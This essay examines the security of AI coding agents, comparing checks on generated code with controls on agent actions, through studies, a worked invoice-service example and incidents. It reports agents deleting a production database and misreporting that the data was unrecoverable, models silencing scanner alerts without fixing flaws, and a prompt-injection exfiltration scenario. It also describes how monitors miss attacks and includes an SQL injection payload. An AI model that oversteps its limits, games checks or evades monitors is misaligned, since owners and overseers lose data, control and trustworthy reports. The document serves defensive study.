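In a repair loop, the agent revises its code in response to a check's report, and the check runs again. This can help even a model that is bad at finding flaws. *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2026) had four open models from 2023 and 2024 write short C programs. Meta's static tool Infer reported 44 flaws in 356 programs, and the researchers judged 39 of the reports correct. When asked whether each program had a particular type of flaw, no model had an F1 score above 30% on any set of programs. But when given Infer's reports and up to six attempts at a repair, the models removed 77% of the reported flaws, and the best two removed 89%.

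The contrast is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The right answer was yes for only 25 of the 1,424 questions each model answered, so even a low rate of false alarms was enough to make a model's precision very low. One model, Gemma 7B, found 23 of the 25 but also answered yes to most of the other questions. The repair rate may be too high because a flaw counted as removed once Infer stopped reporting it. The models are also old, and the best recent ones find about three quarters of the flaws in new code changes. It still seems reasonable that a flaw is easier to repair when a report gives its type and line.

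In Lunghi and colleagues' "Steering" method, a program runs Semgrep after each new line the model writes. If Semgrep raises an alert, the program deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. On the RiskyPy tasks, this raised DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's functional-and-secure rate from 52.5% to 64.4%, and the model produced 1.7 times as much text as without feedback. When the model criticised and rewrote its own finished programs without a static tool, the rate was almost as high (63.5%), but the model produced 18.3 times as much text. The tool's main benefit here was therefore that the model needed far less text to reach a similar rate. As noted earlier, RiskyPy's choice of tasks also favours static tools. No method that Lunghi and colleagues tested helped on all three of their task sets.

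How much a model improves its code depends heavily on the kind of feedback it gets. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds on CWEval, the set of 119 short tasks described earlier. GPT-5.4-mini revised its answers over five rounds, and hidden functional and security tests graded the results. The table shows the gains from the first round to the last, in percentage points.

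| Source of feedback | Gain according to the feedback itself | Gain on the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks run on the program, with a separate verdict on what happened | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| CodeQL | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| A model that reads the code | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Security tests written by a model | 11.8 | −1.7 |

In the last two rows, the loop reports steady progress while the code gets no better. The 1.7-point loss is only two tasks, so it could be chance, but neither method shows any sign of a real gain.

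The first row shows FALCON, the researchers' own system. One model writes scripts that attack the program, without specifying the correct result. FALCON runs the scripts in a sandbox and records what the program does, including the commands it runs and the data it returns. It then looks for crashes and for 21 signs of a successful attack, and uses a model to judge only the unclear cases. The agent receives the attack, the record and the reason for the verdict. By contrast, a model that writes complete security tests must both invent an attack and predict how a secure program would respond. If the prediction is wrong, the agent changes sound code or leaves the flaw in place.

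A record of a program's run is also easier to judge than its code, because the judge has to consider only that one run. In another of their experiments, GPT-5.2 judged 88% of such records correctly, but only 61% of the programs when it judged them from source code.

An attack script can produce false evidence, for instance by replacing the function it is supposed to attack, or by opening a secret file itself and then reporting a leak. FALCON discards such scripts, which made up about 11% of those it generated in a test on whole projects. The gains in that test were much smaller. Across four models, the share of tasks that met the benchmark's security standard rose by between 3.2 and 5.0 percentage points, and the best result was only about 25%. Running attacks gives good feedback, but the attacker has to find the flaw first, which is harder in a large project.

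### Revisions that add flaws

Developers often ask an agent to revise code for reasons other than security. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten secure programs in C and Java. For each program, they ran four separate series of ten successive revisions with GPT-4o, asking for speed, new features, better security, or unspecified improvements. This produced 400 programs. The model received no feedback from tools or people between rounds.

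The number of critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. The original programs had no known flaws, so this increase must be relative to an early round. The average program had 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds and 6.2 in the last three. In one series, a request for speed led the model to remove a bounds check in the first round, and later rounds added more memory errors. Requests for better security led to the fewest vulnerabilities, but still accounted for 38 of the 387 found.

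GPT-4o is an old model, and ten programs are a small sample. Chen and colleagues tested newer models on 24 programs, again for ten rounds. Semgrep found a larger number of serious flaws at the end than at the start in 10.5% of series for GPT-5-nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. They also report 43.7% for GPT-4o, but that figure includes minor flaws, so it can't be used to measure how much models have improved.

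These results do not contradict the success of some repair loops, because most of the requests were for something other than security, and the model got no feedback when it removed a protection.

An obvious remedy is to scan every revision and reject any that adds a flaw. When Chen and colleagues did this with Semgrep, no series ended with more serious flaws than it started with, by Semgrep's count. But Claude Opus 4.5, which reviewed the programs separately, found more security problems at the end than at the start in 20 of 96 series (20.8%), compared with 12 of 96 (12.5%) when nothing checked the revisions. Chen and colleagues suggest that passing the scan encouraged the model revising the code to make riskier changes, but a difference of eight series could be due to chance. When they required revisions to pass both the scan and the functional tests, the figure was 12.5% again. The results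 don't establish that scanning made the code worse, but they give no sign that it prevented the problems Semgrep couldn't detect.

In one of those cases, the user asked for simpler code and the model deleted a function that validated input. The remaining code matched no rule, because pattern rules detect dangerous code, not missing protections. In another, the user asked for an administrator shortcut and the model added a way around the permission check. The full system, which listed such protections and blocked their removal, reduced the share of series with more security problems to 2.1%. It can protect only what it has listed, so it would not have added the invoice service's missing ownership check.

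### Passing a check without removing the flaw

Suppose a security test attacks the invoice search with `x' OR 'a'='a`, and the agent responds by adding these lines before the query:

```python
if " or " in request.args["q"].lower():
    abort(400)
```

The attack now fails, and ordinary searches still work, so the security test and the functional tests all pass. But the program still joins the customer's text into the query. An attacker can search for this instead:

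```sql
x' UNION SELECT id, total FROM invoices --
```

The database then adds every customer's invoices to the result. The agent can do this without intending to deceive anyone, because it was given one failing attack to fix and fixed it. If the check were a pattern rule that looks for plus signs, the agent could pass it by rewriting the query as an f-string, which would still be vulnerable.

Lunghi and colleagues call an alert "silenced" if it disappears while the program remains insecure. On RiskyPy, feedback from static tools significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 of their comparisons, but a separate judge confirmed a significant gain in security in only two. With 73 tasks, some real gains may have been too small to confirm. Still, a team that counted alerts would have greatly overestimated its progress. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code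 Generation* reports a similar problem with PromSec, a method that revises code until the static tool Bandit reports no problems. Bandit's results showed that PromSec improved security, but another scanner's results showed the opposite.

An agent can also act on a scanner's report too readily. On the BaxBench tasks that Lunghi and colleagues used, Semgrep flags a network setting that the specification requires. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite instructions to prioritize the task. Nobody could then reach the server, so attacks and legitimate requests both failed. *PatchIsland* (2026) likewise warns of patches that remove a critical function, which hides a flaw's symptom without fixing its cause. Functional tests guard against this if they cover the function.

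People write incomplete repairs too. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) describes a Java library that let a crafted archive write files outside the chosen directory. In 2016, its developers added a check that each file's path begins with the path of that directory. If the directory is `/tmp/x/target`, the check correctly rejects `/tmp/x/escape.txt` but accepts `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which begins with the same characters even though it is in a different directory. The developers closed this gap more than nine years later by including the final slash in the comparison. During that time, a test that replayed only the original attack would have passed. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) notes more generally that a flaw may still be reachable by another route after a repair blocks the replayed attack.

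Iranmanesh and colleagues measured how often this happens with 101 known vulnerabilities. One agent wrote a working attack, and another repaired the program until that attack failed. The first agent then attacked the repaired program and found another working attack for 41 of the 101. Some of these attacks may have been close variants of earlier ones, because the system checked only that each attack worked and was not an exact repeat. The repair then had to block each new successful attack as well.

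The researchers tested the final repairs on attacks that people had written separately and that neither agent had seen. These attacks are a better measure of success than the ones used in the loop, because a repair that blocks every attack in the loop would score 100% on those by definition. The repairs blocked 84.7% of the unseen attacks on average, compared with 78.1% for a single attempt without the attacking agent. Both methods scored the same on 81 of the 101 vulnerabilities. The average cost per vulnerability rose from $0.45 to $2.09.

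A separate test is useful only if the agent cannot change it. In P2Patch, a program restores any attack file that the repairing agent has altered, and any product code that the attacking agent has weakened. The program also distinguishes a blocked attack from one that failed to run properly. Otherwise, the repairing agent could pass by breaking the build, because an attack cannot succeed on a program that doesn't start.

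For the invoice search, the team could keep the `UNION` attack out of the loop and run it only when the agent reports that it has finished. A parameterized query would stop both attacks, while the filter on "or" would stop only the first. If the code fails this hidden test and the team shows the test to the agent, the agent can write a filter for that attack too, so the team needs another unseen attack to judge the next attempt.

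## Controls on what an agent does

An action control evaluates an operation, its target, the authority behind it and the circumstances. When the agent in the invoice service ran `DELETE FROM invoices`, the operation was to delete every row in a table. The target was a database that other teams also used, and the authority came from a database account that could delete rows. The circumstances were that a developer had asked for a way to search and download invoices, and a test had just failed. The command might have been acceptable if any of these had been different. For example, it would have done no harm on a disposable copy of the database.

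Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager, taking a step towards the user's goal that the user would not approve. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. A prompt injection may have redirected it. Or the model may be pursuing its own goal, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice. The invoice agent either mistook a shared database for its own or was too eager to make the test pass.

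### Actions that nobody requested

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) measures how often agents go beyond what ordinary, harmless requests authorize. An action counts as overeager if the request did not authorize it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads something on a list of sensitive items. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files, two of which are rubbish. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five, including the only copy of the credentials for a production system.

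The benchmark has 500 scenarios, and the researchers ran about 7,500 trials with the products' permission checks switched off. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. OpenHands, an agent that stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products, so the program around a model can matter as much as the model. The researchers kept only scenarios in which a reckless agent would do more damage than a cautious one, so these rates do not describe everyday work.

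Agents overstepped the user's limits much less often when the request stated them. Each scenario came in two versions that differed only in whether they said what the user permitted. In a paired test on Claude Code, the rate of overstepping was 0.0% with that statement and 17.1% without it. The reported significance level implies that only about a dozen scenarios changed, but the full benchmark showed similar differences, of 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points. Qu and colleagues treat this as a problem for benchmarks, since an agent that knows the limits no longer has to infer them. Developers can use the same effect as a safeguard, and a sentence such as "use only your own test database" might have protected the invoices table.

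*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on the systems in which agents run, and reports "benign scope creep at rates up to 17.1%". That figure comes from the paired test, and the full results go up to 27.7%. "Benign" describes the requests better than the actions, some of which destroyed credentials. Rashidi's main point still holds, that none of the six papers on access control deals with actions the agent has permission to perform but the user does not want. The mechanisms in those papers decide only whether an action is allowed in general, without checking whether the user wants it at the time.

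### Limited credentials

An agent can do only what its passwords and keys allow. A database administrator could create an account for the agent and give it these permissions:

```sql
GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON invoices TO coding_agent;
```

The agent could then read and add invoices but not delete them, which would have saved the table. The limit would also have broken any test that deletes the invoices it added, and somebody would have had to fix that.

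A separate test database, with an account that works nowhere else, would have been better. The agent could have deleted anything in it, and the test would have found exactly one invoice in the first place. Setting this up takes some work, but after that it hardly interrupts anyone.

A company can also restrict a credential more tightly than the outside service does. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy, a program that relays requests, running outside the agent's sandbox. The Git program inside the sandbox has a credential for the proxy only. The proxy attaches the real GitHub key only after checking, for instance, that the agent is sending its commits to the permitted branch. Limiting how long a permission lasts can help too. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that grants a permission for one part of a task and withdraws it when that part ends.

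### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. The operating system enforces these limits on each command and every program the command starts, so rewording a command does not get around them. Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to limit both network access, so that a hijacked agent cannot send out the keys it finds, and file access, so that it cannot change the files that keep it confined.

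A sandbox with no network access would have blocked the `DELETE` command if the database ran on another machine. But it would also have blocked the test, which needs the same database. If the developer had then allowed connections to the database, the sandbox would not have blocked the `DELETE` command, because it controls which addresses the agent contacts, not which SQL commands the agent sends. Putting a test database inside the sandbox would have solved the problem.

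Sandboxes can reduce interruptions, since nobody needs to approve a command that cannot affect anything outside the sandbox. According to Inventive HQ's guide to Claude Code, Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The remaining interruptions come from work that needs something outside the sandbox, such as a new package. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises adjusting the sandbox's boundary to fit common, safe work instead of repeatedly approving the same requests. OpenAI lets agents used by its staff reach expected addresses, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

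Anthropic warns that an agent with network access can still leak whatever it can read, and one with write access to a project can still damage it. The boundary can also fail. Rashidi lists four vulnerabilities, all since fixed, in agent tools or their underlying software, including two in Claude Code. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had reached external systems from test environments.

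### Rules on tool calls

The program around the model can compare each tool call with written rules before carrying it out. OpenAI's Codex, for example, lets users allow, forbid, or require approval for commands that begin with certain words. A rule against `DELETE FROM` would have stopped the invoice agent if someone had thought to write it. It would also have stopped the same command on a disposable database, because the rule matches the command's text regardless of which database it targets.

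Lists of forbidden commands are often incomplete. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, which found that 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A list of allowed commands is safer, because anything its author forgot goes to a person for approval. But a short list interrupts people often, which tempts them to write broad rules.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic does not make clear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules, but in either case at least a fifth of users had rules that allowed almost anything.

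### Human approval

An agent can also stop and ask a person before each risky command. A developer who knew that other teams used the database would have refused `DELETE FROM invoices`, but the command does not show whose rows are in the table, and the developer may already have approved dozens of harmless commands that day. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

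Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which another model approves or blocks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so using both would have blocked almost no more commands than auto mode alone.

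Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and developers might read more carefully when their own database is at risk. The fall in refusals during a session suggests fatigue, although a dull paid study could tire people faster than real work.

Human approval interrupts work more than any other control, because the agent waits for every answer, so it makes sense to save it for a few important decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were presumably turned down for their quality rather than their safety, but the rejections show that people read some of what they are asked to approve.

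### Monitors that compare actions with the request

A monitor is a separate model that checks what the agent reads or does. LlamaFirewall includes two monitors, along with the code scanner CodeShield. One monitor, PromptGuard, is a small classifier that searches user messages and tool results for typical attack phrases, such as an instruction to ignore all earlier ones. The other, AlignmentCheck, uses a larger model to check whether the agent's reasoning and actions so far still serve the user's goal.

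Chennabasappa and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines 97 tasks from several fields with prompt-injection attacks.

| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard | 7.5 | 47.0 |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9 | 43.1 |
| Both | 1.75 | 42.7 |

Together, the monitors stopped about 90% of the attacks that would have succeeded, but also about 10% of the tasks the agents would have completed. AlignmentCheck caused most of that loss. If the two monitors missed attacks independently, about 1.2% of attacks would have succeeded against both. The actual figure was higher, so the monitors miss the same attacks more often than they would by chance.

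The researchers tested the monitors on recorded runs of ten models, all under a single type of attack, rather than on live agents. If a monitor raised an alarm at any point, they counted the attack as stopped or the task as lost. A live agent might have recovered from a false alarm and finished its task, and a live attacker might have reworded the instruction. The figures are useful for comparing the two monitors, but they are weak evidence of how either would perform in real use. Chennabasappa and colleagues also call AlignmentCheck experimental and report that it adds considerable delay.

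PromptGuard would not have stopped the `DELETE` command, because nobody had planted an instruction for it to detect, and AlignmentCheck might have allowed it too. The monitor in Claude Code's auto mode is stricter. According to Anthropic, it treats everything the agent decides on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. It would probably have blocked the command, because nobody had asked for a deletion.

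Auto mode's monitor also differs from AlignmentCheck in its input. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. The agent's explanations therefore cannot persuade the monitor to approve an action, and an instruction hidden in a file cannot reach it directly. Anthropic found that adding these explanations and results made the monitor worse at catching overeager actions. However, the monitor would not have received the test results, so it could not have inferred from other teams' rows in them that the database was shared.

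The monitor's first stage is quick and cautious, and flags 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage examines the flagged actions more carefully and releases most of them, so auto mode blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions. Because the second stage can only release actions, it also raised the share of real overeager actions that the monitor missed, from 6.6% to 17%. That test used only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review where mistakes would be very serious.

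### Snapshots and backups

If nothing stops a harmful action, a saved copy may still allow someone to undo it. Git's history covers the project's files but not the rows of a database, so the company would need a database backup to recover the invoices. If the last backup was an hour old, the other teams would lose an hour of changes or have to enter them again. The agent could instead work inside a transaction, a group of database commands that the database can cancel until somebody makes them final.

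Frequent snapshots need not slow the agent down. Rashidi describes DeltaBox, which saves and restores a sandbox in a few milliseconds by storing only what has changed. But a snapshot of the sandbox would not include a shared database outside it.

The backup has to be out of the agent's reach. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the production database of the company PocketOS, along with a backup on the same storage volume. Somebody also has to notice the loss. The invoice test passed after the deletion, so the first complaint would probably have come from another team. A log of tool calls would then help find the cause.

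Snapshots interrupt the agent less than any other control, because they are used only after something has gone wrong. They cannot undo a leak, because restoring the database does not remove the copy an outsider has received.

### How Codex and Claude Code combine these controls

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs commands on a developer's own machine in a sandbox. By default, these commands can write only to the project and temporary folders, and they have no network access. The project's Git history is read-only. When Codex runs on OpenAI's servers, a setup phase can use the network and any secrets the work requires, but the system removes the secrets before the agent starts. Logging of tool calls and approvals is optional and off by default.

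The agent can act inside the sandbox without review, but must ask for approval before acting outside it. Normally a person decides, but users can hand the decision to a second agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a safer default. The second agent refuses critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user has clearly authorized them. If the review fails or takes too long, the action does not run.

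Claude Code relies more on judging individual actions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan. A project's own settings file cannot turn auto mode on, so a downloaded project cannot make this choice for the user. Auto mode first applies the user's rules that forbid commands or require asking about them. File reads and edits inside the project then go ahead without review, while the monitor judges most shell commands and anything that affects files elsewhere. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to let any program run.

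When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person. Claude Code also has a sandbox, which is off by default and covers only shell commands. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless the user has changed a setting.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack both products with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, automatic review cut the attackers' success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off, so nearly all of that resistance came from the models. Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser tools, which lacked protections that Anthropic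 and OpenAI build into theirs.

The `DELETE` command involved no attacker, and the two products would probably have handled it differently. With its default settings, Codex would have asked for approval when the agent first tried to connect to a database on another machine. If the developer had already turned on network access so that the tests could run, Codex would have run the command without review. Claude Code in auto mode would still have sent the command to the monitor, unless one of the user's rules allowed it.

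## Why a check on code cannot replace a control on actions

A team with good code scanners may think it can let its agents work freely, and a team that keeps its agents in a tight sandbox may worry less about the code they write. Neither conclusion follows. The argument has four premises:

1. An output check judges what code will do when other people run it.
2. An action control judges an operation that an agent is performing now, under the agent's own authority.
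3. Some harmful operations leave no trace in the code that the team keeps.
4. An agent can write harmful code using only permitted operations.

So a pass from either kind of safeguard does not settle what the other would find.

Premises 1 and 2 describe the safeguards. Premises 3 and 4 are only claims that certain cases exist, so one example is enough for each. The invoice service provides both examples. The `DELETE` command emptied a shared table without changing the diff. The unsafe search query entered the product through an ordinary project-file edit that the developer had requested.

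Improving either safeguard would not let it replace the other. Even an output check with perfect precision and recall would return the same result whether or not the agent emptied the database table, because the code is the same in both cases. Likewise, the tool call that saves the file has the same target and uses the same authority whether or not the code contains an SQL injection vulnerability. An action control could detect the vulnerability only by analyzing what an attacker could do with the code, which is the job of an output check.

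All four combinations are possible:

| | No harmful operation | Harmful operation |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound code** | The agent writes a parameterized query and tests it on its own database | The agent writes a parameterized query but empties the shared table |
| **Vulnerable code** | The agent joins the customer's text into the query and tests it on its own database | The agent joins the customer's text into the query and empties the shared table |

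Harmful code and harmful actions can still be correlated. A hijacked agent, for example, is more likely to produce both, so a problem found by one safeguard is a good reason to apply the other more closely. But an agent that is cautious about operations may not be cautious about code. Rashidi describes RedCode, a benchmark with more than 4,000 test cases and 19 models, in which agents were more willing to refuse risky operating-system commands than code that was only subtly wrong.

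Security practitioners make a similar distinction. OWASP publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. Its entry *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* attributes excessive agency to too much functionality, permission or autonomy, and distinguishes it from "insufficient scrutiny of LLM outputs", which has a separate entry. OWASP (2026) bases its new edition partly on thousands of real incidents, and SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that both entries remain, with excessive agency in third place. The entry on outputs covers more than code, so the two entries only approximately match the distinction between checks on code and controls on actions.

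### How the two harms differ

| | Flaw in the code | Harmful operation |
|---|---|---|
| **Object judged** | The finished change, or a running copy of the program | One operation, with its target, authority and circumstances |
| **Time of harm** | After release, if anyone exploits the flaw | As soon as the operation runs |
| **Authority used** | The released program's | The agent's, often borrowed from the developer |
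| **Likely attacker** | Someone who sends the program crafted input | Often nobody; otherwise someone who plants text for the agent to read |
| **Means of reversal** | Correct the code, ideally before anyone exploits it | Restore a saved copy, if there is one |

Chennabasappa and colleagues illustrate LlamaFirewall with one scenario of each kind. In the first, a user asks a travel agent (a language model with web tools) to plan a beach trip. An attacker has hidden an instruction in a popular review site, telling the agent to send a summary of the user's chat history to the attacker's address. The agent needs a tool that fetches booking data from other websites, and it can use the same tool to send the summary as part of a web address, which nobody can undo afterward.

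PromptGuard may detect the hidden instruction and discard the page. If it doesn't, AlignmentCheck may detect that the agent has switched from planning a trip to summarizing a conversation, and stop it before it sends anything. CodeShield, which checks generated code, doesn't apply here because the agent is producing an itinerary and the harm would come from a web request.

In the other scenario, a coding agent copies an unsafe SQL query from a popular post to filter users by email domain. Whoever wrote the post meant no harm, so the post contains no instruction for PromptGuard to detect. AlignmentCheck would presumably find nothing either, since the agent is doing what the developer asked. Only CodeShield could flag the query. The flaw harms nobody until the feature is live and someone types SQL into the filter.

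These are worked examples rather than experiments, so they say nothing about how often each case occurs.

The remedy depends partly on the authority a program holds. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that nobody can prevent a language model from being confused in this way. Parameterized queries fix the cause of SQL injection by separating instructions from data, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text and makes no firm distinction between the two.

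David C therefore recommends using ordinary software, rather than another model, to limit what the system can do. He also cites a rule from an online discussion that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. A stranger who writes a hotel review has no right to the user's chat history, so an agent that has read the review should not be able to send that history to an address of its choice. The rule is hard to follow strictly because the travel agent needs both the reviews and the user's plans. Limiting its requests to known booking sites would block this attack and still let the agent do most of its work.

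Output checks are still necessary for SQL injection, even though it has a complete fix. David C writes that websites now rarely have the flaw, but the agents in Wu and colleagues' benchmark usually failed to write code that both worked and avoided it.

A safeguard can be slower when the harm comes later. An output check can run overnight, and if it misses a flaw, a better scanner may find it days later, before an attacker does. An action control must block a harmful operation before it runs, because identifying a harmful `DELETE` command afterwards helps only with the clean-up.

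### The exposed Moltbook database

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted wide attention in January 2026. Its founder said publicly that he had not written any of its code. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that Wiz's researchers found the address and key of Moltbook's database within minutes of browsing the site. Both were in the JavaScript that the site sent to every visitor. Moltbook ran the database on Supabase, a hosting service.

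Supabase designs keys like the visible one to be public and relies on row-level security, a set of database rules that determine which rows each person may read or change. The flaw was that Moltbook had not set up those rules. Anyone with the key could rewrite any post and read the access tokens of 1.5 million agent accounts, tens of thousands of email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys for OpenAI's services.

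Several output checks could have found this. A secret scanner might have reported the key, but a developer who looked it up would have learned that it was meant to be public and could reasonably have dismissed the report. A security test that requested a table without logging in, which is essentially what Wiz did, would have exposed the real problem. A rule requiring row-level security on every table would also have worked if the project's files defined the tables. If somebody had created them through Supabase's website, only a check of the live database would have shown that row-level security was missing.

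An action control would probably have found nothing wrong. No public log shows how the AI built Moltbook, but creating tables and web pages was the AI's job. The flaw was an omitted step, and action controls check only the steps an agent takes. When Wiz read the data, its requests went straight to the database and did not involve the AI that had written the code.

After Wiz reported the problem, Moltbook needed four rounds of repairs over almost three hours. The first round stopped strangers from reading the most sensitive tables, but they could still rewrite posts. The repairs could not recover anything someone had already copied. Wiz sells security products, so it benefits from its general warnings about vibe coding, but its account of Moltbook includes the requests it sent and a timeline of the repairs. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that the company had found the same exposure in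 many other vibe-coded applications.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using an agent from Replit, an online service for building and hosting software, to build an application for SaaStr, his community for software companies. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* gives the customer's account. After nine days of work, some database queries returned nothing, and the agent responded by running commands on the live database that deleted 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles.

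The cause was much the same as in the invoice service. Replit used one database for both development and the live product, which Lemkin had not realised. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had repeated this to the agent eleven times in capital letters. Stating the limits of a task nearly eliminated unauthorized actions in the experiments by Qu and colleagues, but Lemkin's warnings did not prevent the deletion, because an instruction only makes an action less likely. An account without permission to delete rows would have made the deletion impossible.

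No output check could have prevented the loss, because the agent sent these commands directly to the database. Scanning the project after every edit and correcting every flaw would not have saved the records. According to Replit (2025), it had added a scan for common security issues in code on 16 May, two months earlier. Such a scan may be useful against flaws like Moltbook's, but it covers only the application's code.

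Several action controls could have prevented the deletion. A separate development database would have kept the agent away from the live records, and requiring Lemkin's approval might have stopped the command if he had read the request carefully. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) and called it "unacceptable". Within 72 hours, SaaStr reports, he had announced three measures, none of which involves inspecting code: separate databases, better ways to restore old versions, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

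The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but he restored it himself. SaaStr calls the agent's statement a lie, but also says that the agent had no access to Replit's instructions on backups, so it may have made up an answer. In either case, people need to know how to restore their data without asking the agent that deleted it. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* now promises automatic snapshots of connected databases as well as code. However, Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, says that a rollback affects the entire development environment, so it also undoes any good work done since the snapshot.

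### Three objections

Writing a file is an action, since an agent saves its code through tool calls. An action control could therefore inspect every file as the agent writes it, and a team would need only one checkpoint. This is a sensible way to build the software. LlamaFirewall already puts its code scanner and its monitors in one framework, which is often convenient.

But the gate would still have to make two separate decisions, each based on different information. Deciding whether the agent may write to `invoices.py` requires the file's location and what the developer asked for. Deciding whether the code in that file is safe requires the rest of the program and some knowledge of who may see which invoice. A team that bought one product for both purposes would still have to test both parts, because good results on one are weak evidence about the other.

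A single tool call is also often the wrong unit for judging code. An agent might write the download function in one edit and add the ownership check in the next. A gate that judged each edit alone would reject the first, even though the finished change is sound. Flaws can also arise from a combination of edits. One edit could add a helper that runs any query it receives, and a later edit in another file could pass it a query containing a customer's text. An early scan gives the agent useful, quick feedback, but somebody still has to check the finished change.

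An agent may run the code it writes immediately. Any harm the code does is then immediate too, and is done with the agent's authority, so the distinction between code that does harm later and actions that do harm now seems to disappear. Chennabasappa and colleagues note that generated code may go into a product or straight to an interpreter. They mention HeimdaLLM, a tool that checks whether each SQL query a model generates conforms to an access policy.

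Whether a safeguard is a code check or an action control depends on what it decides, not what it reads. HeimdaLLM reads code, but it decides whether a query may run, so it is an action control by the definitions used here. `DELETE FROM invoices` is valid SQL and contains no text from outsiders, so a scanner for SQL injection should pass it, but running it can delete every row in the table. On the other hand, nobody can exploit an unsafely built query in a script that runs once with no outside input.

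Reading code is also an unreliable way to predict what it will do, for the reasons given under Rice's theorem. A sandbox doesn't depend on that prediction. If the sandbox has no network access, a script inside it cannot send anything out, however well the request is disguised. Rashidi makes the general point that a hijacked model cannot carry out an operation if the system around it refuses that operation regardless of intent.

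A control that relies on reading a script must also ensure that the agent runs the version the control approved. Rashidi describes a study of agents that check something, such as a file, and then act after it has changed. Across 66 tasks, the researchers' defences reduced the rate of this error only from 12% to 8%.

In SecureVibeBench, the best pairing of agent and model produced correct and secure code for only 23.8% of 105 C and C++ tasks. Rashidi also cites this result as a warning against relying on well-written code to keep execution safe. The warning is sound, but the figure is weak evidence for it because the benchmark uses real historical vulnerabilities in open-source projects, which generally matter when outsiders can reach the program. Outsiders can rarely reach a script that an agent runs once and deletes.

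**An attacker may plant a flaw in code now and exploit it later.** Suppose an attacker hijacks a coding agent, has it write a vulnerable login page, and exploits the page a month later. The hijacking affected what the agent did, but the harm comes through the code. Chennabasappa and colleagues list this risk and assign all three of their safeguards to it. PromptGuard may catch the attacker's instruction, AlignmentCheck the change of goal, and CodeShield the resulting flaw.

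Using several defences together gives the defender more than one chance to stop an attack, but none of them makes the others unnecessary. An attacker who can practise against the same tools will look for an instruction and a code flaw that get past all of them.

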